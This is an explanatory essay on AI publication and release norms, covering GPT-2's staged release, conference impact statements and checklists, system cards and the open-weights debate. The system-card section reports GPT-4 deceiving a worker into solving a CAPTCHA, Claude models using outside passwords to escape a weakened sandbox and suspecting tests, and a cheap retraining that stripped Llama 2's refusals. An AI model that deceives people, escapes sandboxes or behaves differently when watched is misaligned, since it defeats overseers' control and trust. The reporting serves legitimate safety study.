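| Can they use it? | Easily, if the researcher also publishes a working attack | With some programming if they have the weights, but only after costly training if they have just the paper |
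| Does publication produce defences? | Usually, since programmers can often write a complete repair within weeks | Partly, since researchers can build detectors but writers can learn to evade them |
| Can anyone put them in place? | Yes, because the maker can update most copies over the internet | With difficulty, because websites would have to screen ordinary writing and readers would have to trust less of it |

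The answers differ mainly because machine-written text, like an imitated voice, exploits a habit that people need. People have to believe strangers who write fluently to read news or reviews at all, and if they become suspicious of everything, they will also reject true claims.

The main argument for releasing text generators despite the risks was that they help researchers detect machine-written text. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could study it. Its largest version could recognise text from Grover models 92% of the time, so the team argued that releasing such generators helps defenders. But when the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, those that passed were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them.

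OpenAI's results also weaken the argument that publishing a text generator helps people defend against its misuse. Solaiman and colleagues detected GPT-2's output more accurately with RoBERTa, a language model not designed to generate text, than with a version of GPT-2 of similar size. The detector had to be trained on examples of GPT-2's output, but OpenAI had published a large collection of those in May, six months before it released the full weights. For detection, at least, defenders could get much of what they needed without attackers getting the model.

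The framework compares benefits and harms without measuring either, so two people can use it and still disagree about GPT-2. Someone who trusts OpenAI's forum monitoring may conclude that few attackers could have used the model and that release was safe. Someone who thinks about later models may worry more about the last two rows of the table, because text from better models will be harder to detect and readers' habits will be no easier to change. Publication also helps defenders less if they can build a similar model themselves. Facebook employed many AI researchers who could probably have done so, so it had less to gain than a small website did.

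### Why researchers disagreed

The differences of belief that Whittlestone and Ovadya identified all appeared in the dispute over GPT-2. Zhang disagreed with OpenAI about the risk because he expected the public to adapt, as it had to edited photographs. Lipton disagreed about whether withholding the model would work. Many people in policy circles were thinking about the future, so they could agree with Lipton that GPT-2 was ordinary and still approve of the decision. Someone who considers openness a basic duty of science would reject any restriction, and more evidence about misuse would probably not change their mind.

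Whittlestone and Ovadya began with a conflict in the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of AI principles. One principle supports restricting access when misuse would endanger public health or safety, while another calls for AI research to stay open to everyone. They suggested that a trusted procedure could ease the conflict, because a laboratory could not then cite misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. The field would have to agree on who decides, how they decide, and who pays for the process. With GPT-2, OpenAI had chosen the partners, judged the evidence and decided when to release each version.

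In 2017, two years before GPT-2, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an article on the strategic implications of openness. In a passage that Crootof quotes, he distinguished openness about science, source code, data and safety techniques from openness about a project's capabilities, goals, plans and governance. He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term, but thought that openness about science and code could later intensify competition between developers and leave them less room for safety measures that cause delay. He was more favourable to sharing safety techniques and goals in both periods.

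In Bostrom's categories, OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-2's capabilities and about its own fears and plans, but closed about the data and weights, where its critics mostly wanted openness. Bostrom's concern about a race also differs from OpenAI's concern about spammers. A model that is useless to criminals might still help a competitor catch up, and OpenAI would not have detected that by monitoring forums.

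### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

OpenAI had helped Partnership on AI begin a project on publication norms in 2019. At its meetings, some researchers said that the social consequences of their work were not their concern, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. In May 2021, Partnership on AI published six recommendations, two for each of three groups:

- **Researchers** should report more about their work in their papers, including its possible consequences, and should discuss those consequences with colleagues throughout a project.
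- **Research leaders** should review the consequences early, while a team can still change its plans, and should praise people who find a problem.
- **Conferences and journals** should judge how well authors discuss consequences. They should also set up a separate process, with experts from several fields, to decide what to do about a risky paper.

The last of these recommendations is the most carefully reasoned. Partnership on AI wanted ordinary reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of dangers, and other experts to judge the danger for themselves. Suppose two teams submit papers on the same way of imitating voices, and only one describes the crimes it would make easier. If reviewers reject papers because of the dangers that authors list, they will punish the honest team and teach everyone else to keep quiet. Under the recommendation, the separate experts could instead suggest cutting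 some details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

Partnership on AI also proposed that researchers write more about consequences when their contribution is larger. This would spare those who made small improvements from repeating well-known warnings. But Partnership on AI acknowledged that it could also tempt researchers to understate their achievements so that they could write less about risk.

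Partnership on AI listed other ways its advice could fail. Reviewers were already overworked, and researchers might treat the new requirements as a formality. A discussion of misuse could give criminals ideas, and a completed review could make people feel safer than they were. The organization suggested exploring an advisory body like the American board that reviews dangerous biological research, but admitted this approach had limits. That board had once recommended removing parts of a paper, then changed its mind after seeing a revised version.

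### What the field adopted

In 2019, several groups at least partly followed OpenAI's example. The Grover team gave some researchers early access to its largest model but did not release the weights until several months later. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released a text generator only in a size it considered equivalent to the public versions of GPT-2 and Grover. Hugging Face, a language software company, withheld some of its models and explained how people could misuse its chatbot. Salesforce drew on the Partnership on AI's early work in deciding to publish its own model. CSET still judged that researchers had not agreed on firm norms by the end of the year.

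Peer review changed more visibly. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring impact statements in 2020, before the six recommendations appeared, and introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. The idea of an independent decision-maker made less progress. OpenAI's partners had depended on OpenAI for their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who got early access to a model, so that auditors could publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access. In its 2021 recommendations, Partnership on AI wrote that the field still lacked common norms for publication and deployment.

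Staged release remained one option among several, with no agreed timetable. Later developers who worried about misuse could instead keep the weights private and restrict access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's GPT-2 report, reviewed the choices in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) and noted that serious research on a model's social effects can take weeks, months or even years. In 2022, Stability AI tried to allow time for such research by offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later.

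## What research papers say about harm, 2018 to 2026

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work as short, peer-reviewed papers at annual conferences. For one year, starting in 2020, the NeurIPS conference required papers to include an impact statement on the work's possible consequences for society. Researchers have since studied what authors wrote under that requirement, what they wrote once the statement became optional, and how they answered the checklists that conferences now use.

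### What influential papers promoted

Before these rules existed, influential papers rarely mentioned harm. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and another leading conference, ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers because these both reflect and shape what the field values.

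Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality that a sentence presented as desirable. For instance, "Our method is the first to train in under an hour" would count towards both novelty and efficiency. The researchers started with a list of ethical principles and users' rights so that they wouldn't miss them, and added other values as they found them. They also rated how fully each paper explained what social need it served and discussed possible harm.

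Of the 100 papers, 96 promoted performance, 89 the ability to generalise, 84 efficiency and 77 novelty. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. One paper discussed negative consequences, one only mentioned them, and the other 98 did not mention them.

Two people rated 40% of the papers separately. They agreed only moderately about which values a paper promoted but substantially about the ratings for social need and harm, and with a result of 98 out of 100, differences in judgement are unlikely to have changed much. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, because less famous papers about a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, may have discussed harm more often.

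Of these papers, 68% mentioned no societal need, and only 4% argued rigorously that the work met one. Most addressed their capability claims only to other researchers, rather than advertising benefits to society while hiding the harms.

### Counting sensational words

Authors can also oversell their work to one another. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) measured sensational language in NeurIPS abstracts. They used categories that other researchers had published in 2022, such as importance, novelty, rigour, scale and usefulness. A program counted the words in these categories and divided the total by the length of the abstract.

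The rate of sensational words rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or from about two to a little over three in a 200-word abstract. It rose more slowly in a comparison group of papers from outside machine learning. The gap widened after late 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that these tools amplify hype, but they did not test which authors had used one.

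Rangarajan and Krishnan describe sensational language as wording that goes beyond the evidence. The program counts words without checking them against the evidence, so it cannot show whether a paper exaggerates. AI systems improved greatly between 2015 and 2024, so some of the stronger words may have been accurate. "Robust" can be a boast, but it is also a technical term for a system that keeps working when its input is disturbed. One category covers words about problems, so a paper that warns of a danger in strong terms might also score highly.

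The count also leaves out exaggeration in plain language. "Our program understands stories" contains no sensational word, but it is the kind of claim Drew McDermott mocked in 1976. The rise is therefore good evidence that authors changed their tone, but weak evidence that more of their claims were false.

### The proposal to use peer review

In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) wanted reviewers to use their power to keep papers out of conferences to get authors to discuss harms as well as benefits. The twelve computer scientists had first posted their proposal online in March 2018, through a group of young researchers within the computing society ACM. They compared their field to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects.

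Under the proposal, reviewers would insist that authors discuss all the reasonable consequences of their work, good and bad, and cite references to support the discussion. As a first test of what was "reasonable", authors would have to address any relevant harm that had already received significant press coverage. For example, a researcher who designed a new system for hiring people online to do small tasks would have to discuss the very low pay common in such work. The researcher might then redesign the system or suggest extending minimum-wage laws to cover the workers.

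Hecht and colleagues would still let authors publish a paper that both they and the reviewers agreed would do more harm than good. They wanted reviewers of grant proposals to be much stricter, because taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. They also wanted universities to consider a researcher's choice of projects when hiring and promoting. Partnership on AI later emphasised the danger of punishing authors for being honest about harm. A conference that followed Hecht and colleagues' plan would avoid that danger, but a researcher hoping for promotion would still have a reason to play down the harm.

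*The ethics of computer science* (Gibney, 2018), a *Nature* interview with Hecht, called the proposal controversial and reported that authors who failed to disclose harmful consequences would risk rejection. Hecht warned that computer science might otherwise become like the oil and tobacco industries.

Hecht and colleagues thought that nearly all papers in many parts of computer science claimed some benefit to society. Birhane and colleagues' count does not support this for influential machine-learning papers. The description may fit grant applications and press releases better, since their writers have to persuade people outside the field.

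### What authors wrote in 2020

NeurIPS adopted much of the idea two years later. Authors had to describe both positive and negative outcomes, in a section that did not count towards the page limit. Those whose work was very theoretical could write that the section was not applicable. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the instructions were confusing. The organisers told authors that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

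*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words. In 10% of the papers, the authors effectively declined to write a statement, some with just the words "Not applicable". The share was 2% for papers on applications and 25% for theory papers, so most theory papers contained some attempt even though their authors had permission to skip it.

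Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" in the statements and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. They called this measure crude, since an author can describe a benefit, such as helping hospitals, without using any of these words. Still, 80% of the statements contained at least one word for "negative", while Birhane and colleagues had found only two papers in 100 that mentioned harm. The two studies used different methods and different kinds of paper, but the gap is so large that the rule requiring the statements probably explains most of it.

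The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis, while most research teams had no such specialists. The statement resembled the system cards that companies later published with their models.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements, chosen at random, and sorted the consequences into themes. The most common was efficiency, in 30% of them. Some authors explained how a more efficient method would save energy or money, but others simply presented efficiency as good in itself. Consequences for people outside the field were often less common, as these examples show:

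| Theme | Share of statements | A benefit that authors described | A harm that authors described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 24% | More varied data could correct a bias in existing data | Genetic risk scores work best for people of European ancestry and could widen gaps in health |
| Privacy | 19% | Phones could process personal data without sending it elsewhere | Cheaper devices could make surveillance more common |
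| Environment | 10% | Faster training could reduce energy use | Training large models produces carbon emissions |
| Jobs | 6% | Skilled workers could get more done | Automated calls and texts could replace community health workers |
| News and media | 6% | Software could detect fake news | Image-editing tools could produce misleading pictures |

Some authors listed many benefits and ended with a single sentence of warning. One team, after describing the good its work could do, noted that its method, like any other based on reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), might have military uses. The warning is true, but it would be equally true of hundreds of other papers, so readers learn little about this one.

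### The checklist and the optional statement

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. Authors instead completed a checklist covering matters such as reproducibility and whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The conference encouraged this discussion but no longer required it. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, although the organisers allowed one extra page for it and the other new material.

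Most authors stopped discussing societal impact in 2021. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, searched that year's papers and appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. A hand check of a dozen of the other papers found no discussion that the search had missed. In 2020, 90% of papers had at least attempted a statement. Some of those attempts were empty, so real discussion fell by less than these figures suggest. Even so, much of the writing in 2020 seems to have depended on the requirement.

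Liu and colleagues then read 231 statements from 2021 closely. The organisers had asked authors to focus on harm, but 36% of the statements discussed benefits, and some discussed only benefits. Authors attributed potential harm to malicious users in 14% of the statements and to people who might use the method in the wrong setting in 18%. They proposed a way to reduce the harm in only 11%, and had put one into practice in about 2%.

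The authors passed responsibility to others in several ways. Some told practitioners to take care, without explaining how. Others left their paper's problems to future work, or wrote that every paper in their area shared them. This last argument is the hardest to dismiss, because one team cannot repair a whole field. But if every team makes this argument, nobody deals with the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe had objected to a similar excuse, that someone else would soon publish the same thing.

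### Ethics review

A checklist depends on authors judging their own work, whereas an ethics review brings in an outsider. At NeurIPS in 2021 the process worked as follows:

1. An ordinary reviewer flagged a paper and could explain the concern.
2. Specialist ethics reviewers read the paper and recommended changes.
3. The authors replied.
4. A senior reviewer, called an area chair, considered both kinds of review and decided on the paper. In rare cases the chair accepted it only on condition that the authors made the changes.

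In 2020, the ethics reviews carried a vague threat of rejection. From 2021, the conference said openly that it could reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, though the organisers described the process as educational.

Liu and colleagues studied all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. About a fifth of the reviews raised policy questions, such as missing proof that a university board had approved an experiment on people or animals. About 70% raised broader concerns, including discrimination, surveillance and the use of questionable data. Reviewers asked authors to add something in two-thirds of the reviews and to remove something in only 6%. They asked for a fuller description of a danger about twice as often as they asked for steps to reduce it.

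One reviewer advised a team to delete experiments in which a program predicted whether people were attractive. Another asked a team to stop using a collection of 80 million small images that its creators had withdrawn, and the team agreed to replace it. Authors responded to 56 of the 96 reviews, and when the reviewer had suggested a change, they were always willing to make at least part of it.

That is the best evidence that outside review changes papers, but Liu and colleagues recorded only what authors promised, not what they later published. The reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, remained private, so outsiders cannot tell whether ethical concerns contributed to any of the rejections. If they did, reviewers would have had the most influence in those cases.

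Ethics reviewers also sometimes accepted the argument that the whole field was responsible for a problem. One wrote that a single set of authors should not have to answer for a doubtful but well-established dataset. This is fair to the authors, who may have had no better data, but it also means reviewers will find it harder to object to a bad dataset as more researchers use it.

### Conference rules by 2026

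NeurIPS now has a code of ethics that covers both harm caused during research and the wider effects of the results. Under its checklist guidelines, the organisers will reject any paper submitted without the checklist, before reviewers read it. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of statistical methods, includes the completed 16-question checklist. One question is whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society, and another is whether the authors have safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors may answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and must explain either of the last two answers to the question on social effects.

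Under the guidance, authors should mention a possible harm if there is a direct path to it from their work. For example, a team that improves the quality of image generators should mention that people could use them to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos. But a team that speeds up training in general need not mention that someone could then train a deepfake generator faster.

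Dening and colleagues compared ways of predicting how long it takes for an event, such as a patient's death, to occur. They answered "not applicable" because they saw no obvious or direct link between their work and harm. This answer is reasonable under the direct-path test. But under the same guidance, authors should also consider the effects of a technology that is used as intended but gives wrong results, which could happen at a hospital that chose a method because of this comparison. Careful readers could therefore disagree about whether "not applicable" was the right answer.

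Forms vary by conference. ICML's 2025 template still required a separate impact statement, but authors could meet the requirement by leaving its ready-made text unchanged. That text was, in effect, a statement that the work would advance machine learning and might have many social consequences, none of which needed special mention. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences cover language technology, uses a checklist of 23 questions. Every author must answer whether the paper discusses limitations and whether it discusses risks.

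### The 73,922 answers from EMNLP 2025

Conferences usually keep completed checklists private, but in 2025 EMNLP, a large conference that uses the ACL checklist, published those of its accepted papers. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) used a language model to extract 73,922 checklist answers from 3,214 papers. They checked the checklists of 71 papers by hand and found only three errors. Of the 3,214 papers, 1,809 were in the main track and 1,405 were in Findings, a second track for work that reviewers often consider narrower or less thoroughly tested. The figures below are for the main track unless stated otherwise.

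The checklist has five general questions and 18 more specific ones. If the answer to a general question is "yes", the authors must say where in the paper they dealt with each specific point, or explain why they did not. Authors answered "yes" more often to questions about reproducing their experiments than to those about ethics and social effects.

Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the possible risks of their work. This figure apparently combines the "no" and "not applicable" answers to the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" The study counts only 223 "no" answers, about 12% of the papers, so the answer for around two in five must have been "not applicable". "Dismissed" is too strong for some of these answers. "Not applicable" may be right for a paper that compares ways of counting syllables, though not for one that builds a tool for identifying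 anonymous writers. An author who answers "no" admits to not discussing risks but does not claim that there are none.

The "yes" answers are also unreliable, because some authors who claimed to have discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical faults. Jinnath and Zhao did not measure how often this happened, so the share of papers that really discuss risk could be well below the remaining 47%.

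Jinnath and Zhao classed 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers as poor because they had ten words or fewer. Of 2,074 explanations, 213 were blank. Length is a rough guide to quality, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge. "We used AI only to correct grammar" fully answers the question about AI assistants, but it would count as poor because it has seven words, while a vague sentence of eleven words would pass.

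The blank answers are harder to excuse. Authors who answered "no" to the question about risks left the explanation empty 17.1% of the time, more often than for any other question, compared with 3.1% for the question about AI assistants. Authors could evidently explain their answers when they wanted to. They may have done so more often for the question about AI assistants because they feared readers would think a chatbot had written the paper.

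The study's abstract says that 6% of checklists contradicted themselves, but its detailed results put the figure at 15.5% of main-track papers (281 of 1,809) and 18.1% of Findings papers. The detailed figures are safer to use because the study breaks them down by checklist section. Typically, a team answered "no" when asked whether it had used or created any data, code or models, then "yes" when asked whether it had documented them. Teams gain nothing from this mistake, so it suggests haste more than dishonesty.

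Jinnath and Zhao recommend a form that closes the specific questions once someone answers "no" to the general one, which would prevent these contradictions. They also want the form to reject blank explanations and reviewers to look more closely at papers that do not discuss risk. Their suggested minimum word count seems less useful, since authors could meet it by padding.

Authors also have a reason to answer "yes" whether or not it is true. Jinnath and Zhao cite a 2023 study in which Ian Magnusson and colleagues examined 10,405 submissions that used an earlier checklist. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, though this may be because better papers earned more "yes" answers. But Magnusson and colleagues also found that some authors gave the same answer to every question, including some who answered "yes" throughout.

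### Objections and evidence of benefit

Researchers had raised most of the objections to these rules by the end of 2020. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 people, 37 of whom had submitted a paper, about the new NeurIPS statement. Of the respondents, 44% favoured framing the requirement as "broader impact" and 56% opposed it. The survey recruited through social media and research mailing lists, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer.

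One respondent called the statement "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". The burden on each team was small, since the vast majority spent less than two hours on it. But NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions that year, so even an hour per statement would add up to about five years of full-time work. More than three-quarters of those who submitted a paper believed reviewers had ignored their statements. If they were right, most of that time was wasted, and the better remedy would be to have someone read the statements.

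Another respondent objected to the guesswork: "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Hecht and colleagues had expected this complaint, and replied that researchers already speculate when they promise benefits and that many harms are easy to foresee. For example, they wrote, it was obvious years in advance that driverless vehicles could disrupt the job market. This is a good answer to an author who has promised to reduce road deaths, but a weaker one to the many authors who make no promises to society.

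Theorists have the best case for an exemption. Someone who proves that a certain type of algorithm always reaches an answer may have no particular use in mind. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that in 9% of the statements they sampled, authors foresaw no harm, or no consequences at all, because their work was theoretical. In another 10%, authors called their work theoretical but still described possible effects. One team explained how its results could help others design tools that prevent leaks of private information. Theorists can sometimes say something useful, and a rule that exempts them without an explanation gives them no reason to try.

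The EMNLP results strongly support the complaint that authors treat the rules as box-ticking. One respondent to the 2020 survey predicted that authors would copy from earlier years' papers. Hecht and colleagues also expected stock statements, but thought even these would be better than silence. That benefit is doubtful when the same sentence would fit any paper, because readers learn nothing from it. Partnership on AI also warned in 2021 that a completed form can make people feel safer than they are.

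There is also some evidence of benefit, though less. A few survey respondents valued the thinking behind the statement more than the statement itself, and one wrote that the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". About 16% of those who had submitted a paper did not rely only on their co-authors, and some of them asked for outside help. Ashurst and colleagues found some long, careful statements among the perfunctory ones. They also argued that one year, with little guidance and few examples, was too short to judge what the requirement could achieve. In the survey, 92% of respondents said examples would have helped.

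These studies measured what authors wrote. None measured whether a statement or checklist prevented any harm, or even whether a team changed its research because of one. Authors usually fill in a conference form after they have finished the work, when the easiest change left is to add a paragraph.

### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place before research begins. University ethics boards protect people who take part in experiments, but usually not those whom a finished technology might affect. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who described the scheme in 2021, designed it to fill that gap. Researchers who apply for a grant from one of the university's AI programmes also write a short statement on how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement and can ask for changes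 or a discussion. The researchers do not receive the money until they complete the process.

The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve the people affected, misuse, and unrepresentative data. In a survey of researchers who had been through the review, 58% said that it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to use it again. They may have been generous because the colleagues surveying them also ran the scheme. Even so, the panel seems to have influenced project design more than conference reviewers, who can rarely do so.

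Suppose a team wants to build a program that detects depression from people's social media posts. A conference reviewer who reads the finished paper can ask for a paragraph about employers who might use the program to screen job applicants. A panel that reviews the proposal can ask the team to work only with patients who have agreed to take part, or to build a version that runs on the patient's phone and sends nothing to anyone else. The panel's requests would be expensive or impossible to meet after the team had collected its data.

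A conference could not easily copy the scheme. Stanford's panel had 41 proposals to discuss, while NeurIPS had more than 9,000 submissions in 2020 and only a few months to review them. The threat to withhold a grant also works only on researchers who need one, and a company that pays for its own research can ignore it. In 2020, 39% of accepted NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry.

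## Company safety reports and open models, 2020 to 2026

After 2020, companies increasingly introduced their most capable models in documents they published themselves, often on the day a product went on sale. Conference rules did not apply to these documents, no reviewer could reject them, and until 2025 no major law set out what they had to contain. Even so, they became the main place where developers discussed the risks of their models.

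### From model cards to the GPT-4 report

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell of Google and eight colleagues proposed that developers publish a short, standard report with each model, so that buyers, policymakers and other developers could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. A model card would have nine sections. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes several of them, including the data used for training and testing, the way the developer measured performance, and the risks the developer foresaw. One of the two example cards in the 2018 paper covered a program that detects smiles. It gave error rates separately for men and women and for younger and older people, so a buyer could see which groups the program served badly.

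*What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that developers usually described the training but often left out the harder sections on limitations and test results. It also found that a good card moderately increased downloads, which gives developers some incentive to write one.

GPT-3 could write advertisements, computer code or fake reviews, and nobody could list all its uses in advance, so OpenAI could not test it for each one the way a developer can test a smile detector for its obvious use. OpenAI described the model in a research paper in May 2020 and opened a paid service the next month. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply, while the company kept the weights. OpenAI said that the income would pay for research, that few outsiders could run such a large model, and that it could cut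 off customers who misused it.

Researchers could study GPT-3's replies if OpenAI gave them access to the service, but they couldn't examine the weights, and OpenAI could change the model between experiments. In September 2020, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model itself, so restricting access protected a valuable product as well as limiting misuse.

In its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. An attached system card of about 60 pages covered the model's dangers. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave, and OpenAI printed harmful answers from an early version beside the finished model's replies. In one test, the model persuaded a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have poor eyesight.

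The same report said a good deal about how GPT-4 could cause harm but gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding them. It had checked whether exam questions appeared in the training data, but outsiders could not repeat the check without the data.

### Reading a system card

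The name "system card" reflects that a company tests the filters and rules around a model as well as the model itself, since customers encounter both. Anthropic published a system card with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 November 2026. The card begins with a short summary of the training, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a section-by-section commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

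Anthropic's staff choose and run most of the capability tests. One measures whether the model can find software flaws that have already been published. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 such flaws, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. The launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), puts more striking results first, such as two solved problems in the physics of black holes and a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours to produce. Outsiders can check a proof or a physics calculation, but they can do much less to check Anthropic's claim that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found for an unnamed security firm had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried.

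The safety tests cover biological weapons, automated AI research, hacking, harmful requests and the model's behaviour as an agent. Anthropic also writes and scores most of these. In one test, it placed the model in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program, and deliberately weakened that isolation. Most of the more than 1,800 tasks could be solved only by getting out of the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside it in 3.1% of tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

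That looks like a large improvement in a few months, but both new models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently at work, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' conduct harder to predict. Besides these tests, Anthropic relies on records of the model's work inside the company, outside testers and attempts to read the model's internal states.

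Three organisations tested the model before release: the UK government's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The card has a section on METR's capability findings. Anthropic decides whom to invite and when, so a tester who needs more time or better access has to ask Anthropic, which is waiting to launch the model.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them. But the companies tested only models that were already public, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to release those models.

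Anthropic itself decides whether to release its models. It judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low and offered Fable to everyone, with filters that pass most risky requests about hacking or biology to an older model. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes the same arrangement. Critics can object only after a launch, as Mowshowitz did in strongly disputing the November card's judgement on automated AI research.

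Readers or the company sometimes catch smaller errors. Two days after publishing its June 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures in which "Mythos" appeared instead of "Fable". This mistake matters more than a misspelling because the two have different safeguards.

The people who write these documents may also have doubts about the companies that publish them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He thought that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. Mowshowitz reproduces his statement in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

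### The dispute over open weights

The safety results in a system card may no longer apply once the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then change the model. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 retraining Meta's open Llama 2 chat model. Afterwards it refused almost none of the harmful requests it had been trained to refuse.

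Supporters of open weights argue that they make models easier to scrutinize. A researcher who holds the weights can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, look inside it to see how it reaches an answer, and publish an unwelcome result without losing access. Supporters also point to users such as a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside company but can run an open model on its own computers. They worry, too, about a few companies deciding who may use a powerful technology. In 2020, Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private the year before, helped found EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who built open models in the style of GPT-3.

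Opponents of releasing model weights mainly argue that a developer cannot recall them once they are published. The developer can publish a safer version, but criminals will keep the old one. Even a carefully tested model may become more dangerous later if somebody finds a better way to retrain it or connects it to new tools.

Much of the argument concerns what a release should be compared with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They set out six steps:

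1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Gather evidence of how much an open model adds to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose five of 100 untrained people can carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and seven of 100 can do so with an open model. The model's marginal risk is the two additional successes. A study that tests only the group with the model would count all seven and overstate the model's danger. Kapoor and colleagues proposed steps for assessing marginal risk and found that most earlier studies of misuse had left some of them out. They concluded that the evidence was too thin to measure the marginal risk of open models for many threats.

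People can accept this test and still disagree about what to do while the evidence is thin. Supporters of openness argue that nobody should restrict a useful technology without proof that it adds to the danger, while opponents argue that developers should first prove that it doesn't, because a release can't be undone. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency leaned toward the supporters' view, recommending that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet.

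Developers who apply the test repeatedly can also miss a large total increase. If two more people succeed with each new model than with the last, every release passes a test that allows an increase of two. After ten releases, 25 of the 100 people succeed instead of five. Comparing every model with a fixed starting point would reveal the change, but it would also lead a developer to withhold a model that adds almost nothing to those already available.

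OpenAI used a version of the test in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI took this as a reason to release the weights. This was stronger evidence than testing only the finished model, which was trained to refuse harmful requests. But the case for release still depends on how much effort the researchers put into the attack and on OpenAI's judgement that a slight increase in biology capability was acceptable.

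Open weights also do not show what data a developer used or what dangers it found. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on how much they disclose. In its third edition, two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 out of 100. Three much more influential developers of open models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, below the average for all companies.

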